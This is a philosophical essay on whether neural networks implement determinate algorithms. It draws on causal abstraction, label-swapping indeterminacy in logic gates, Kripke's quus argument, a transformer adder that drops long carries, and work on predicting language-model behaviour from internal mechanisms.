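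The results on Pythia give linear maps some support. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, while the IIA of the complex maps was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to think the model stores the value linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may do part of the task. The experiment with known algorithms shows that linear maps find the right algorithm when the values are stored simply. It can't show whether networks usually store them that way, because the researchers trained those networks to keep each value in its own set of neurons.

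Which algorithms a network implements depends partly on the network and partly on which maps we allow between its activations and the algorithm's variables. Experiments can test whether a network keeps a given value along a direction, and sometimes it doesn't. But researchers have to decide how much computation the map may do before they stop crediting the network with the algorithm, and experiments can only show what follows from that decision. Researchers who report whether a network implements an algorithm should therefore always state which maps they allowed.

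### Implementation without explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard are willing to accept this permissive notion of implementation. They read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because it holds even if implementation requires the right causal and counterfactual relations. They consider the theorem's map faultless for control, as they do the translation between the two models of hierarchical equality, because it tells us how to set each variable separately and guarantees the result. They even suggest using the proof as a recipe for building such controls.

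The control is real but isn't much use, because to build the map we must already know what the algorithm would answer after every swap. We therefore can't learn anything about the network from the map that we didn't put into it. Without limits on the map, the claim that a network implements an algorithm means little more than that the network is big enough and gets the answers right.

Geiger, Harding and Icard would accept much of this, because they think some true claims about implementation explain nothing. They expect a good explanation to predict how a system will handle new inputs and respond to further training. For that, the values we pick out have to be ones the network uses on new inputs. An artificial map built around shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect the network to treat arrows the same way.

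Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find variables in language models and could then predict how the models would behave on variants of a task, including some where other prediction methods failed. In one task, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variant states the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Such predictions can fail, so they give us a reason to prefer one map to another that doesn't depend on a preference for linear maps. Geiger and colleagues therefore don't expect one restriction on maps to suit every case, since the right one may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another.

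## If every activation and weight is known, can the function still be undetermined?

Limits on alignment maps can exclude artificial algorithms, but they don't always leave a single function. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) describe cases in which one physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which of them it actually computes. They call this computational indeterminacy and list AI among the fields it could affect. The claim is much weaker than Putnam's, because the rival functions all have to fit the system's real causal structure. It also doesn't depend on ignorance, since people with a complete record of a network's weights and activations can still disagree about what its states stand for, which states count as the same, and which outputs are mistakes.

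### Swapping the labels

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. We can't say which logical function the gate computes until we decide which voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
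|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

Measuring the voltages more carefully wouldn't help, because both columns already agree with every measurement. Fresco and colleagues trace the idea to Ralph Slutz, an electronic engineer who gave a similar example around 1950.

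An artificial neuron can have the same ambiguity. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are always 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and the bias is −1. Its output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁, x₂ | Output | If 1 means "yes" | If 0 means "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | no, no → no | yes, yes → yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | no, yes → no | yes, no → yes |
| 1, 0 | 0 | yes, no → no | no, yes → yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | yes, yes → yes | no, no → no |
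| Function | | AND | OR |

Suppose x₁ is 1 when the front door of a house is locked, and x₂ is 1 when the back door is locked. The neuron is active when both doors are locked and inactive when at least one is unlocked. "AND" describes when the neuron is active in terms of locked doors, and "OR" describes when it is inactive in terms of unlocked ones.

Not every function changes when we swap the labels. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is still a NOT gate after the swap. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, count that 12 of the 16 possible two-input gates do change. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf add that a circuit built only from gates that don't change won't change either. These results assume that the whole system uses the same code, but a neural network doesn't have to. One neuron could be active for "yes" and the next active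 for "no". If the inputs and the output can have different codes, the neuron above could also compute NAND or NOR, and a NOT gate could be copying its input.

The same thing happens with numbers. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, consider a device that adds, turning inputs of 1 and 2 into 3. If we read each number x as 2ˣ, the inputs are 2 and 4, the output is 8, and the device multiplies. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths, and the marks are spaced so that the result gives the product. Rotation in the modular arithmetic networks is similar.

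Méloux and colleagues left swaps of 0 and 1 out of their counts for the XOR networks. This is sensible because the swapped versions predict exactly the same behaviour, but it means that their totals, though already large, don't include this kind of ambiguity.

### Does a full description of the gate settle the matter?

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf find it too uninformative to reply that "AND" and "OR" are just two names for one mechanism and that we should say only that the gate computes one or the other. They think a scientist who finds such a gate in a brain should investigate what surrounds it, since that might show which function explains the animal's behaviour.

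Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, gives an example of how the surroundings can matter. A gate connects two touch sensors to a robot arm, and its output is low only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, touching a sensor produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so touching either sensor moves the arm. In the other, touching a sensor produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only when both sensors are touched. We would explain the arm's behaviour by saying that the same gate computes OR in the first set-up and AND in the second. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

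Frances Egan, the philosopher whose book Shagrir was discussing, disagrees in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. Egan points out that the gate receives different voltages in the two set-ups, which is a causal difference, not a difference in meaning. How the gate reacts to each voltage depends on its own causal organisation. According to Egan, once we have specified what the gate does under every voltage, its computational description is fully determined.

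Egan is right that we can explain every movement of the arm by following the voltages, without mentioning what they represent. But the specification of the gate is the same in both set-ups, so we can't use it to decide whether to call the gate AND or OR. Egan could answer that this choice isn't part of the computational description but, as Shagrir points out, that fits badly with Egan's view that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes. The other option is to use the causal facts about the sensors and the arm to decide. The function then depends on something outside the gate, though not necessarily on what the voltages represent.

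Philosophers still disagree about the role of meaning here. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) uses indeterminacy to argue that what a state represents can be causally relevant even if the computation isn't sensitive to it. Egan and Shagrir agree that facts outside the gate determine which function it computes, and this point matters more for someone studying a neural network. In a network, we also know everything that any inner neuron connects to.

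### Where to draw the line between 0 and 1

Shagrir's best-known example, described in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), is a device whose inputs and output each have three levels: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6 volts) and high (7 to 10 volts). The example doesn't involve swapping labels. The table shows the device's output.

| | Second input low | Second input medium | Second input high |
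|---|---|---|---|
| First input low | low | medium | medium |
| First input medium | medium | medium | medium |
| First input high | medium | medium | high |

To treat this device as a gate with two values, where low is 0 and high is 1, we have to count medium as one or the other. If medium counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If medium counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR.

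Shagrir argues that both groupings satisfy the conditions Chalmers and others have set for implementing a program. Both groupings use the same voltages in the same places, put neighbouring voltages together, and hold for all nine combinations of inputs, including any that never occur. Putnam's construction for the rock, by contrast, used arbitrary groups and covered only one sequence of events.

Larger devices can be ambiguous in the same way. Shagrir pairs this gate with another whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are high, the first gate outputs high and the second outputs medium. If medium counts as 0, the outputs are 1 and 0, which is 2 in binary, and the pair of gates adds its inputs. If medium counts as 1, both outputs are 1, and the device is two OR gates side by side. Shagrir claims that one can build devices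 of any size with two readings of this kind.

Another of Shagrir's gates outputs high when both inputs are high, low when at least one is low, and medium otherwise. This gate computes AND whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are medium, the gate receives two 0s and returns 0 under the first grouping, and receives two 1s and returns 1 under the second. So people who agree that the gate computes AND can still disagree about what it computed on a particular run.

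Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish functional indeterminacy, which concerns which physical states we group together as one state, from interpretative indeterminacy, which concerns what the grouped states stand for. Some devices have one problem without the other, but one of their examples has both. Its output voltage is the product of its two input voltages, which fall in three separate bands between 0 and 0.9 volts.

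- If voltages above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest as 0, the device computes AND.
- If we keep those groups but swap the labels, it computes OR.
- If we treat each voltage as a number, it multiplies.
- If we read each voltage as its logarithm, it adds.

The first and third descriptions group the voltages differently. The second has the same groups as the first, and the fourth has the same groups as the third, with only the meanings of the states changed.

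Grouping is also a practical problem in trained networks. In one of the XOR networks, a neuron counted as a NAND gate or a NOR gate depending on the cut-off.

### Describing the mechanism and nothing else

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that we can fully specify the computation without choosing between the groupings, by describing the three levels of Shagrir's device and how it turns inputs into outputs. "AND" and "OR" appear only when we treat the three levels as two. Dewhurst agrees that the device's logical function is undetermined until someone says what its states represent, but denies that this makes the computation undetermined. His view is a version of the mechanistic account of computation, which identifies a computation by the parts of a system and what those parts do.

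A drawback of this view is that very few systems would perform the same computation. A two-level adder and a three-level adder would perform different computations even if we used both to add the same numbers. Because any two devices differ physically in some way, Dewhurst admits that the argument might imply that no two systems are ever computationally equivalent. One response is to let experts decide which physical differences matter, and another is to accept the result. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf object that, on this view, an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would not compute the same function as one working between 50 and 100 volts. The strict version would be hard to accept for neural networks. Two networks trained from different random starts have different weights almost everywhere, so we couldn't say that they perform the same computation even if both add by rotation.

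Fresco and Miłkowski try to explain how different devices can perform the same computation without appealing to meaning. They count two systems as computationally equivalent if both have the same number of distinct signals, the same number of processing units, and the same relations between input and output signals. A gate that runs on water can therefore match one that runs on electricity. This criterion doesn't determine which function the gates compute, and Fresco and Miłkowski concede that people could still use either one for AND or for OR. It is also harder to apply to neural networks. An electronic gate usually has two distinct signals, but a neuron's activation can take a huge number of values, so someone again has to decide which values to group together as the same signal.

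The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also defends a mechanistic account but accepts that one device can perform several computations. According to Shagrir, Piccinini thinks the way a device interacts with its surroundings determines which one matters. Suppose the three-level device controls an arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and medium outputs have the same effect, so we should group them and say the device computes AND.

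Shagrir answers that the arm might also have three levels, with a large movement for high, a medium one for medium, and none for low. We would then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as moving. We could ask next whether the arm reaches an apple, but a medium movement might reach small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown that such facts always determine how to group the levels, not that this must go on forever. The answer probably varies from case to case. When something downstream treats two levels alike, as the first arm does, Piccinini's method gives a good reason to group them. If no such thing exists, Dewhurst's full description seems better than either grouping.

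### Quus and broken machines

The remaining argument, about errors and untested cases, comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a person who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant quaddition, or "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On this view, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5. Kripke calls this wild, but every answer the person has given so far fits both functions.

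We can answer this version for a neural network by running the network on 68 + 57. But the sceptic can then choose a function that differs from addition only on inputs we can't test. If a network accepts numbers of up to five digits, we can't use its outputs to distinguish addition from a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are at most 99,999 and gives 5 otherwise. This matters if we claim that the network has learned addition, which is defined for numbers of any size, but not if we claim only that it adds numbers of up to five digits.

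Kripke applied a similar argument to machines in a 1984 lecture. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from a transcript, using multiplication as the example.

1. We might say that a machine multiplies if it gives the product of any two numbers. But a real machine has limited memory, so it can't do this for every pair.
2. We might say instead that the machine implements an ideal program with unlimited memory. But real machines sometimes malfunction and eventually break down, so their outputs don't fully match this program. They also fit other programs, such as one for "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and 0 otherwise.
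3. We might then say that the machine would give the product if it didn't malfunction. But a machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and a physical description covers only what the machine does. The same event could be a malfunction in a machine for multiplication and normal operation in a machine for something else.

Jeff Buechner describes the problem as circular in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). We have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we have to already know the function to tell which events are breakdowns. We rarely notice this with ordinary machines because we know what their designers intended. Burgess reports that Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky.

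If a fault in the chip running a trained network changes a result, we can call that a malfunction, as with an ordinary machine, because engineers have specified the arithmetic that the chip should perform with the weights. But nobody specified the procedure that the weights carry out. If the chip performs every operation correctly and the network still gives an answer we don't want, Kripke's question arises again about that procedure.

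### An adder that drops long carries

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a network that gives such answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. It learned to add well, but it has to produce the answer from left to right, giving the first digit immediately after reading the question. People adding on paper start from the right and carry as they go.

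To compute a digit in the middle of the answer, the network uses three columns. One attention head deals with the two digits in that column. Another checks whether the column to the right adds up to at least 10, which produces a carry, or to exactly 9, which would pass on a carry from further right. A third head checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry. The network can therefore detect a carry only from one or two columns away. Quirke and Barez predicted from this analysis that the network would do badly on longer chains of carries, and experiments confirmed it.

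*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) reports that the network gets about 1 per cent of sums wrong, such as 77778 + 22222. Getting the correct answer, 100000, requires carrying a 1 from the units through four columns that each add up to 9. The table works through this sum using the procedure that Quirke and Barez wrote out for the network.

| Column | Sum of the two digits | Carry detected | Digit given | Correct digit |
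|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 2 = 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1, from the units | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1, from the units through the tens | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 7 + 2 = 9 | None | 9 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 7 + 2 = 9 | None | 9 | 0 |

The procedure gives 99000. The network's answer could differ, because it uses a variant for the leading digits that Quirke and Barez didn't work out.

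We can say that the network adds but gets long carries wrong, or that it perfectly computes a different function, "short-carry addition", in which a carry travels at most two columns. Both descriptions agree with every weight, activation and output. The analysis by Quirke and Barez explains why the answer is 99000, but it gives us no reason to call this answer wrong unless we already assume that the task is addition.

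Nobody has ever seen a person use quus, and the sceptic relies on cases we haven't tested. The adder, however, really does give unusual answers, and we could in principle record its output for all 10 billion questions. We would then know its function on five-digit numbers completely, but we would still have two accounts of which outputs were errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human version of this problem, in which someone who always forgets to carry says that 19 + 19 is 28. If what people mean depends only on how they are disposed to answer, then "28" is the correct answer for whatever this person means, even though we want to say that they mean addition and make mistakes.

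### What would an ideal version do?

Some philosophers reply that we should look at how a person or machine would behave in ideal conditions. Simon Blackburn compares this to saying that a fragile glass would break on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, we might say that people would correctly add two gigantic numbers if they could keep repeating the procedure they use for small ones.

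The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's objection that these cases are different. We can imagine the glass on another planet without changing the glass itself, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add numbers that large. We can learn little about that person's actual dispositions from what they would do with such a brain.

Trained adders are a good test of this reply because we can see what the idealisation would involve. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained larger, two-layer networks, most of which got more than 99.999 per cent of sums right. These networks classify each column as one that definitely produces a carry, one that might pass a carry on because it adds up to 9, or one that does neither. They then work along the columns to determine which of the possible carries are real. This procedure contains a step that the one-layer network lacks,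 although one could still call it the ideal version of the one-layer procedure. We could also extend the one-layer procedure to longer numbers while still limiting carries to two columns. We prefer the extension with unlimited carries because we already think the network should be adding.

In Jared Warren's version of the reply, which doesn't require imagining a larger brain or network, people mean addition if they nearly always give the sum in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested, and if the ratio of other answers to sums approaches zero as they answer more questions. Critics object that we can't define normal conditions to exclude every function like quus without assuming that the person means addition. The one-layer adder is a simpler problem for this account because it drops long carries even in perfect conditions. If its error rate stays at about 1 per cent, the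 ratio never approaches zero, so by Warren's standard it wouldn't count as adding at all, although most people would say it adds fairly well.

Another reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis held that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, which needs an extra clause for large numbers, and that we should choose the most natural function that fits the evidence. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and Boghossian doubts that Lewis's idea of naturalness applies to mathematical functions. Even if Lewis is right about quus, the reply doesn't help much with the adder, because its answers fit short-carry addition, which also has a fairly simple rule, rather than ordinary addition.

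### Networks that already deal in words and pixels

Some of these problems disappear at the inputs and outputs of a real network. The software around a language model assigns each token to a piece of text, and an image classifier takes in pixel values and returns scores for categories such as "cat". People have already made these assignments, so we can't swap the labels on the inputs or outputs. The software also contains a rule for turning the scores into a single token or category, so we don't have to group the outputs ourselves, and there is no equivalent of the arm's medium movement.

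Fixing the labels of a network's inputs and outputs doesn't determine the labels inside it. If we feed the output of the neuron from the start of this section into a second neuron that returns 1 minus its input, the whole network computes NAND. We can say that the first neuron computes AND and the second reverses it. We can also let an inner value of 0 mean "yes", so that the first neuron computes NAND and the second passes the answer on. Both accounts predict the same result for every intervention. Choosing between them matters only if we want to claim that the network represents something, such as both doors being locked, rather than its opposite.

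Grouping can also remain open inside a network. Shagrir notes that two programs can have the same inputs and outputs but divide a device's internal states differently, with one program treating as a single state what the other treats as two. In a neural network, though, we can often see how later neurons use a value. Consider a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h = x₁ + x₂.

Suppose a neuron h adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. One later neuron might compute max(0, h − 1), which is 0 when h is 0 or 1, and 1 when h is 2. This groups the middle value with 0, so h serves as an AND gate. Another part of the network might compute 1 − max(0, 1 − h), which is 0 when h is 0, and 1 when h is 1 or 2. This groups the middle value with 2, so h serves as an OR gate. If the network subtracts the first result from the second, it computes XOR and uses both groupings at once.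 Dewhurst's advice to give the full description works well here, because once we say that h counts how many inputs are 1, we don't need to decide whether it is really an AND gate or an OR gate.

However, even a full description of the network, with the meanings of its inputs and outputs fixed, doesn't determine whether an answer is an error. In the adder, each digit token already stands for an ordinary digit, so if the network gives the same answer to 77778 + 22222 as the written procedure, its output means ninety-nine thousand. That answer is wrong for addition but right for short-carry addition, and we can't tell from the digits, weights and activations which of the two the network was supposed to compute.

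## What could supply the missing specification of the task?

The one-layer adder's answer to 77778 + 22222 is a mistake if its task is ordinary addition, but nobody can determine from its weights that this is its task. Something else has to specify the task, such as the meaning of the inputs and outputs, the purpose the network serves, how its outputs were scored in training, how its later parts use its earlier parts, or the interests of whoever is asking. There is also a serious argument that nothing is missing, because a trained network already contains its own explanation.

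### What the inputs and outputs mean

On semantic accounts of computation, the function a system computes depends on what its states represent. Shagrir takes this view of electronic gates, and the philosopher Mark Sprevak also uses meaning to decide what a system computes. Michael Rescorla, whom *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites, holds that in many important cases in cognitive science, a system implements a computation only if it represents the same things as the computational model does.

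If we accept this, we can use what each state means to decide its label. A gate whose high voltage means "locked" computes AND because of that meaning. We can also use meaning to decide how to group states, for instance if low and medium voltages both mean "don't move". In causal abstraction, the requirement could limit us to interventions on states that represent something, which might exclude many artificial alignment maps.

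But we then need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another, and Fresco and colleagues point out that this is itself a difficult problem. For states inside a network, using meaning to choose the algorithm can also be circular. Many philosophers think such states get their meaning from their causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs to their three-gate algorithm stand for shapes and faces, and that the output stands for yes or no. On this view, the variable for the second pair means "these faces have the same expression" because of its place in the algorithm, so we would need to know the algorithm before we could use the variable's meaning to choose it.

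This circle doesn't arise for inputs and outputs whose meanings people assign. But fixing what the digits mean didn't settle whether the adder's 99000 was an error. If we said the output means "the sum of these two numbers", 99000 would be false, but we would have used the task to interpret the output.

### What the network is for

A heart that stops pumping has failed, because pumping blood is part of the reason animals have hearts. Teleofunctional accounts extend this idea to computation, holding that what a system computes can depend on which of its effects explain why it exists. This lets us judge when a system has made an error without relying on a theory of meaning.

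Defenders of one such account imagine a plankton with two light sensors, each of which registers darkness, dim light or bright light. It drifts when both sensors register darkness, swims upwards when both register bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. Shagrir's three-level device follows the same pattern. If the plankton's ancestors survived because swimming up in bright light took them to food, only upward movement matters, and the system computes AND. If they survived because any movement took them away from competitors, sideways movement matters too, and the system computes OR.

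On this view, if an exact physical copy of the plankton formed by chance, it would not have the function of computing either. Defenders accept such consequences and add that a new system can acquire a function over time. This dependence on history is easier to accept for neural networks, because people give them their purposes and can give identical copies different purposes.

Knowing a network's purpose isn't enough to identify its algorithm, since many algorithms would serve the same purpose. A more awkward problem is that many networks have no single purpose. People use the same language model to translate, write code and answer questions, and an output that suits one use may be a mistake in another.

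### What training rewarded

We can often look up a network's objective, the formula that scored its outputs during training, whereas for an animal we have to reconstruct what natural selection favoured. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats a task as a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Training data and an objective supply both. Harding connects this view of tasks to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea of a task function, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

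This determines which answers counted as mistakes during training, but only on the training inputs. For example, ordinary addition and addition modulo 100 give the same answers for all pairs of non-negative integers below 50, so a network trained only on such pairs may learn either. If training tends to favour simpler functions, that could help explain which one the network learned, but it wouldn't establish which one it should have learned.

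The data can also contain errors. Suppose a writer mistakenly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A language model scores better on next-word prediction for that sentence by predicting "Sydney", although this is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know the capital.

Harding adds that modern language models are trained in several stages with different objectives. BERT first learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Researchers can then train it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. GPT-3 can try to work out whom "she" refers to in a sentence without any training stage for that task. Its original objective, predicting the next token, covers everything it writes, so we can't use that objective to distinguish this task from the others.

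### How later parts use a value

Harding also proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property.

In Harding's invented example, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains which experiments would support each criterion. If a probe can read the part of speech from the activations, that is evidence of information. If the model does worse when we remove this information, that is evidence of use. If the model does better when we push the activations towards the correct part of speech, that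 is evidence of misrepresentation. We would learn much more from these experiments than from BERT's error alone.

The criterion of use excludes some tempting descriptions. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. For example, 25 is 34 in base 7, because 25 = 3 × 7 + 4, so the digit in the sevens place is 3. For a number N, a base B and a place D, the answer is

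⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula suggests that the network raises B to the power D, divides, rounds down and takes a remainder.

The networks answered correctly for 99.83 per cent of new combinations of number and base, and probes recovered the quotient N / Bᴰ very accurately from the position of D in the prompt. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that position with values from another prompt. The answer never changed when the other prompt had a different number or base, but when it had a different D, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The output positions therefore took only the value of D from that position, even though the quotient was also available there. The researchers didn't fully work out the final calculation, so the networks might still divide in some other way.

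How a network uses a signal can't show which of two properties the signal represents if those properties always occur together. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that if removing information about either property has the same effect on behaviour, we can't tell which one the model relies on. For example, when an adder carries from the units, the last digit of the correct sum is always smaller than either number's units digit. A signal that seems to mean "the units add up to at least 10" could equally mean "the sum's last digit is smaller than either units digit".

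The criteria also presuppose a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation shouldn't do so, and that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself. The first objection matters more for deciding what counts as an error. In Harding's account, a representation is incorrect because it leads later parts of the network to treat an input incorrectly, and the task supplies the measure of good outputs. The criteria can therefore locate an error inside the network only once we have a standard from elsewhere.

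Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this problem using a network that almost follows the three-gate algorithm. For one pair of different items, it enters the state that normally means "same" and gives the wrong answer. We naturally say that it has misrepresented the pair. But an algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, perhaps because it predicts more, or because a larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. In the second case, the larger system supplies the standard for which answers are correct.

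### Who is asking?

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a good explanation suits the goals, interests and background knowledge of its users. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that someone who needs a guarantee about a network's performance may want a much more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer the network roughly.

People's interests can settle every choice left open so far. A shopkeeper can decide that the task is to total prices, that it covers totals above 100, and that an error of one penny matters. In a sense, anyone could then make any answer correct by choosing a suitable task. This is a limited problem, because choosing subtraction as the task doesn't make an adder subtract. The adder just does the chosen task very badly, and how badly is a fact about the adder.

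A better objection is that the person asking isn't always entitled to choose the task. If a till undercharges customers, it is making mistakes even if the researcher studying it is interested only in its circuits. Likewise, when a network already has a job, researchers can choose what to investigate based on their interests, but what counts as an error depends on the job.

### Can prediction choose the task?

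Geiger, Harding and Icard think we should judge explanations mainly by what they predict. They think it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction provides if we only wanted to explain one fully specified input–output pattern in one network at one moment. But we almost never want only that. We usually see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training.

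They argue that this favours simple, general algorithms. A short description of a task may also be close to the method an efficient learner finds, because both use the same regularities.

Their main evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The study asks whether knowing how a model gets familiar questions right helps predict when it will get unfamiliar ones wrong. The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, on five kinds of task. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

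1. Take an algorithm that earlier researchers have proposed for the task, and use DAS to find where the model stores one of its intermediate values. For indirect objects, this value is whether the right name comes first or second.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy the activations that hold this value into runs on prompts that the model has already answered correctly.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer after each swap.
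4. Predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct if its answers after the swaps usually agree with the algorithm's.

They changed the prompts in ten ways that lowered the model's accuracy, such as giving prices in a different currency. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives four of the ten results, with the best score for each kind of confidence measure.

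| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy, before and after | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects with names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions with different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
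| Multiple-choice questions with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. It was less useful where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence.

This is good evidence that causal descriptions can tell us something about new inputs. It also gives us a reason to reject some descriptions that pass the swap test. Huang and colleagues found places in early layers where swaps had almost exactly the predicted effects, but the values there were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it then answers correctly. If two places have similar IIA, they would prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

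However, the experiment doesn't select the task, because the researchers supplied the function that defines a correct answer. For prices, the answer is yes if

lower limit < price < upper limit.

By this rule, an item that costs exactly $10 doesn't cost "between $5 and $10", though many English speakers would say it does. Even if we can predict the model's answer accurately, we still have to decide which rule it should follow. The researchers also used their knowledge of the task when they treated the currency as irrelevant. Changing dollars to lira throughout doesn't affect the comparison, but it would matter if the model had to decide whether someone could afford the item.

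"Adds, but drops long carries" and "performs short-carry addition" both predict 99000, so prediction can't separate them. Huang and colleagues didn't test further training, but it wouldn't settle the question either, because we would have to choose the new answers ourselves. The adder may learn to handle long carries if we train it on more ordinary sums, but it will probably keep dropping them if we train it on short-carry answers. Either result would only show what the network can learn. Prediction therefore rules out bad candidates, sometimes very effectively, but several tasks can remain.

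### The case for an explanation inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask instead what makes one explanation truer to a network than another. They argue that when a network learns to generalise, it forms internal structure that captures regularities in its training data. They call the network's computations over these learned representations its ur-explanation, the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its own structure. Researchers try to uncover this account much as physicists try to discover particles that nobody can see directly.

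Their definition of explanatory faithfulness compares each stage of a proposed algorithm with the corresponding layer of the network. If the algorithm gives the state sᵢ at layer i and the network has activations xᵢ, the explanation is faithful to the extent that

sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from a given distribution.

This is much more demanding than matching outputs, so researchers can be wrong about a network even when their explanation fits all of its outputs.

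To argue that such explanations exist, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories successfully predict new facts, which would be miraculous if the theories were far from the truth. We should therefore believe that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they describe are real. Neural networks also predict new cases successfully. By the same reasoning, their internal states probably correspond to real features of the world, and their computations to real regularities.

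They then apply the same argument to the researcher's explanation. If it accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet Harding's three criteria, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to have little to do with how the network works. Their example is Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition in terms of rotation. That account predicts too many details of the network for its success to be luck, so the argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks circuit descriptions are just convenient stories.

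Faithfulness is well defined only once we have specified the distribution of inputs, a rule for comparing the algorithm's states with the network's activations, and a measure of how close they are. The network itself doesn't determine these choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that both the level of precision and the way of measuring it depend on the researcher's purposes.

They also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but the no-miracles argument supports this claim much less. Success is evidence that an explanation is approximately true, but two different explanations can both be approximately true. Alice's and Bob's accounts of XOR both agree with every activation in their small network. The full trace of a network's arithmetic also matches every layer perfectly, so besides requiring faithfulness, we need to prefer shorter and more illuminating explanations.

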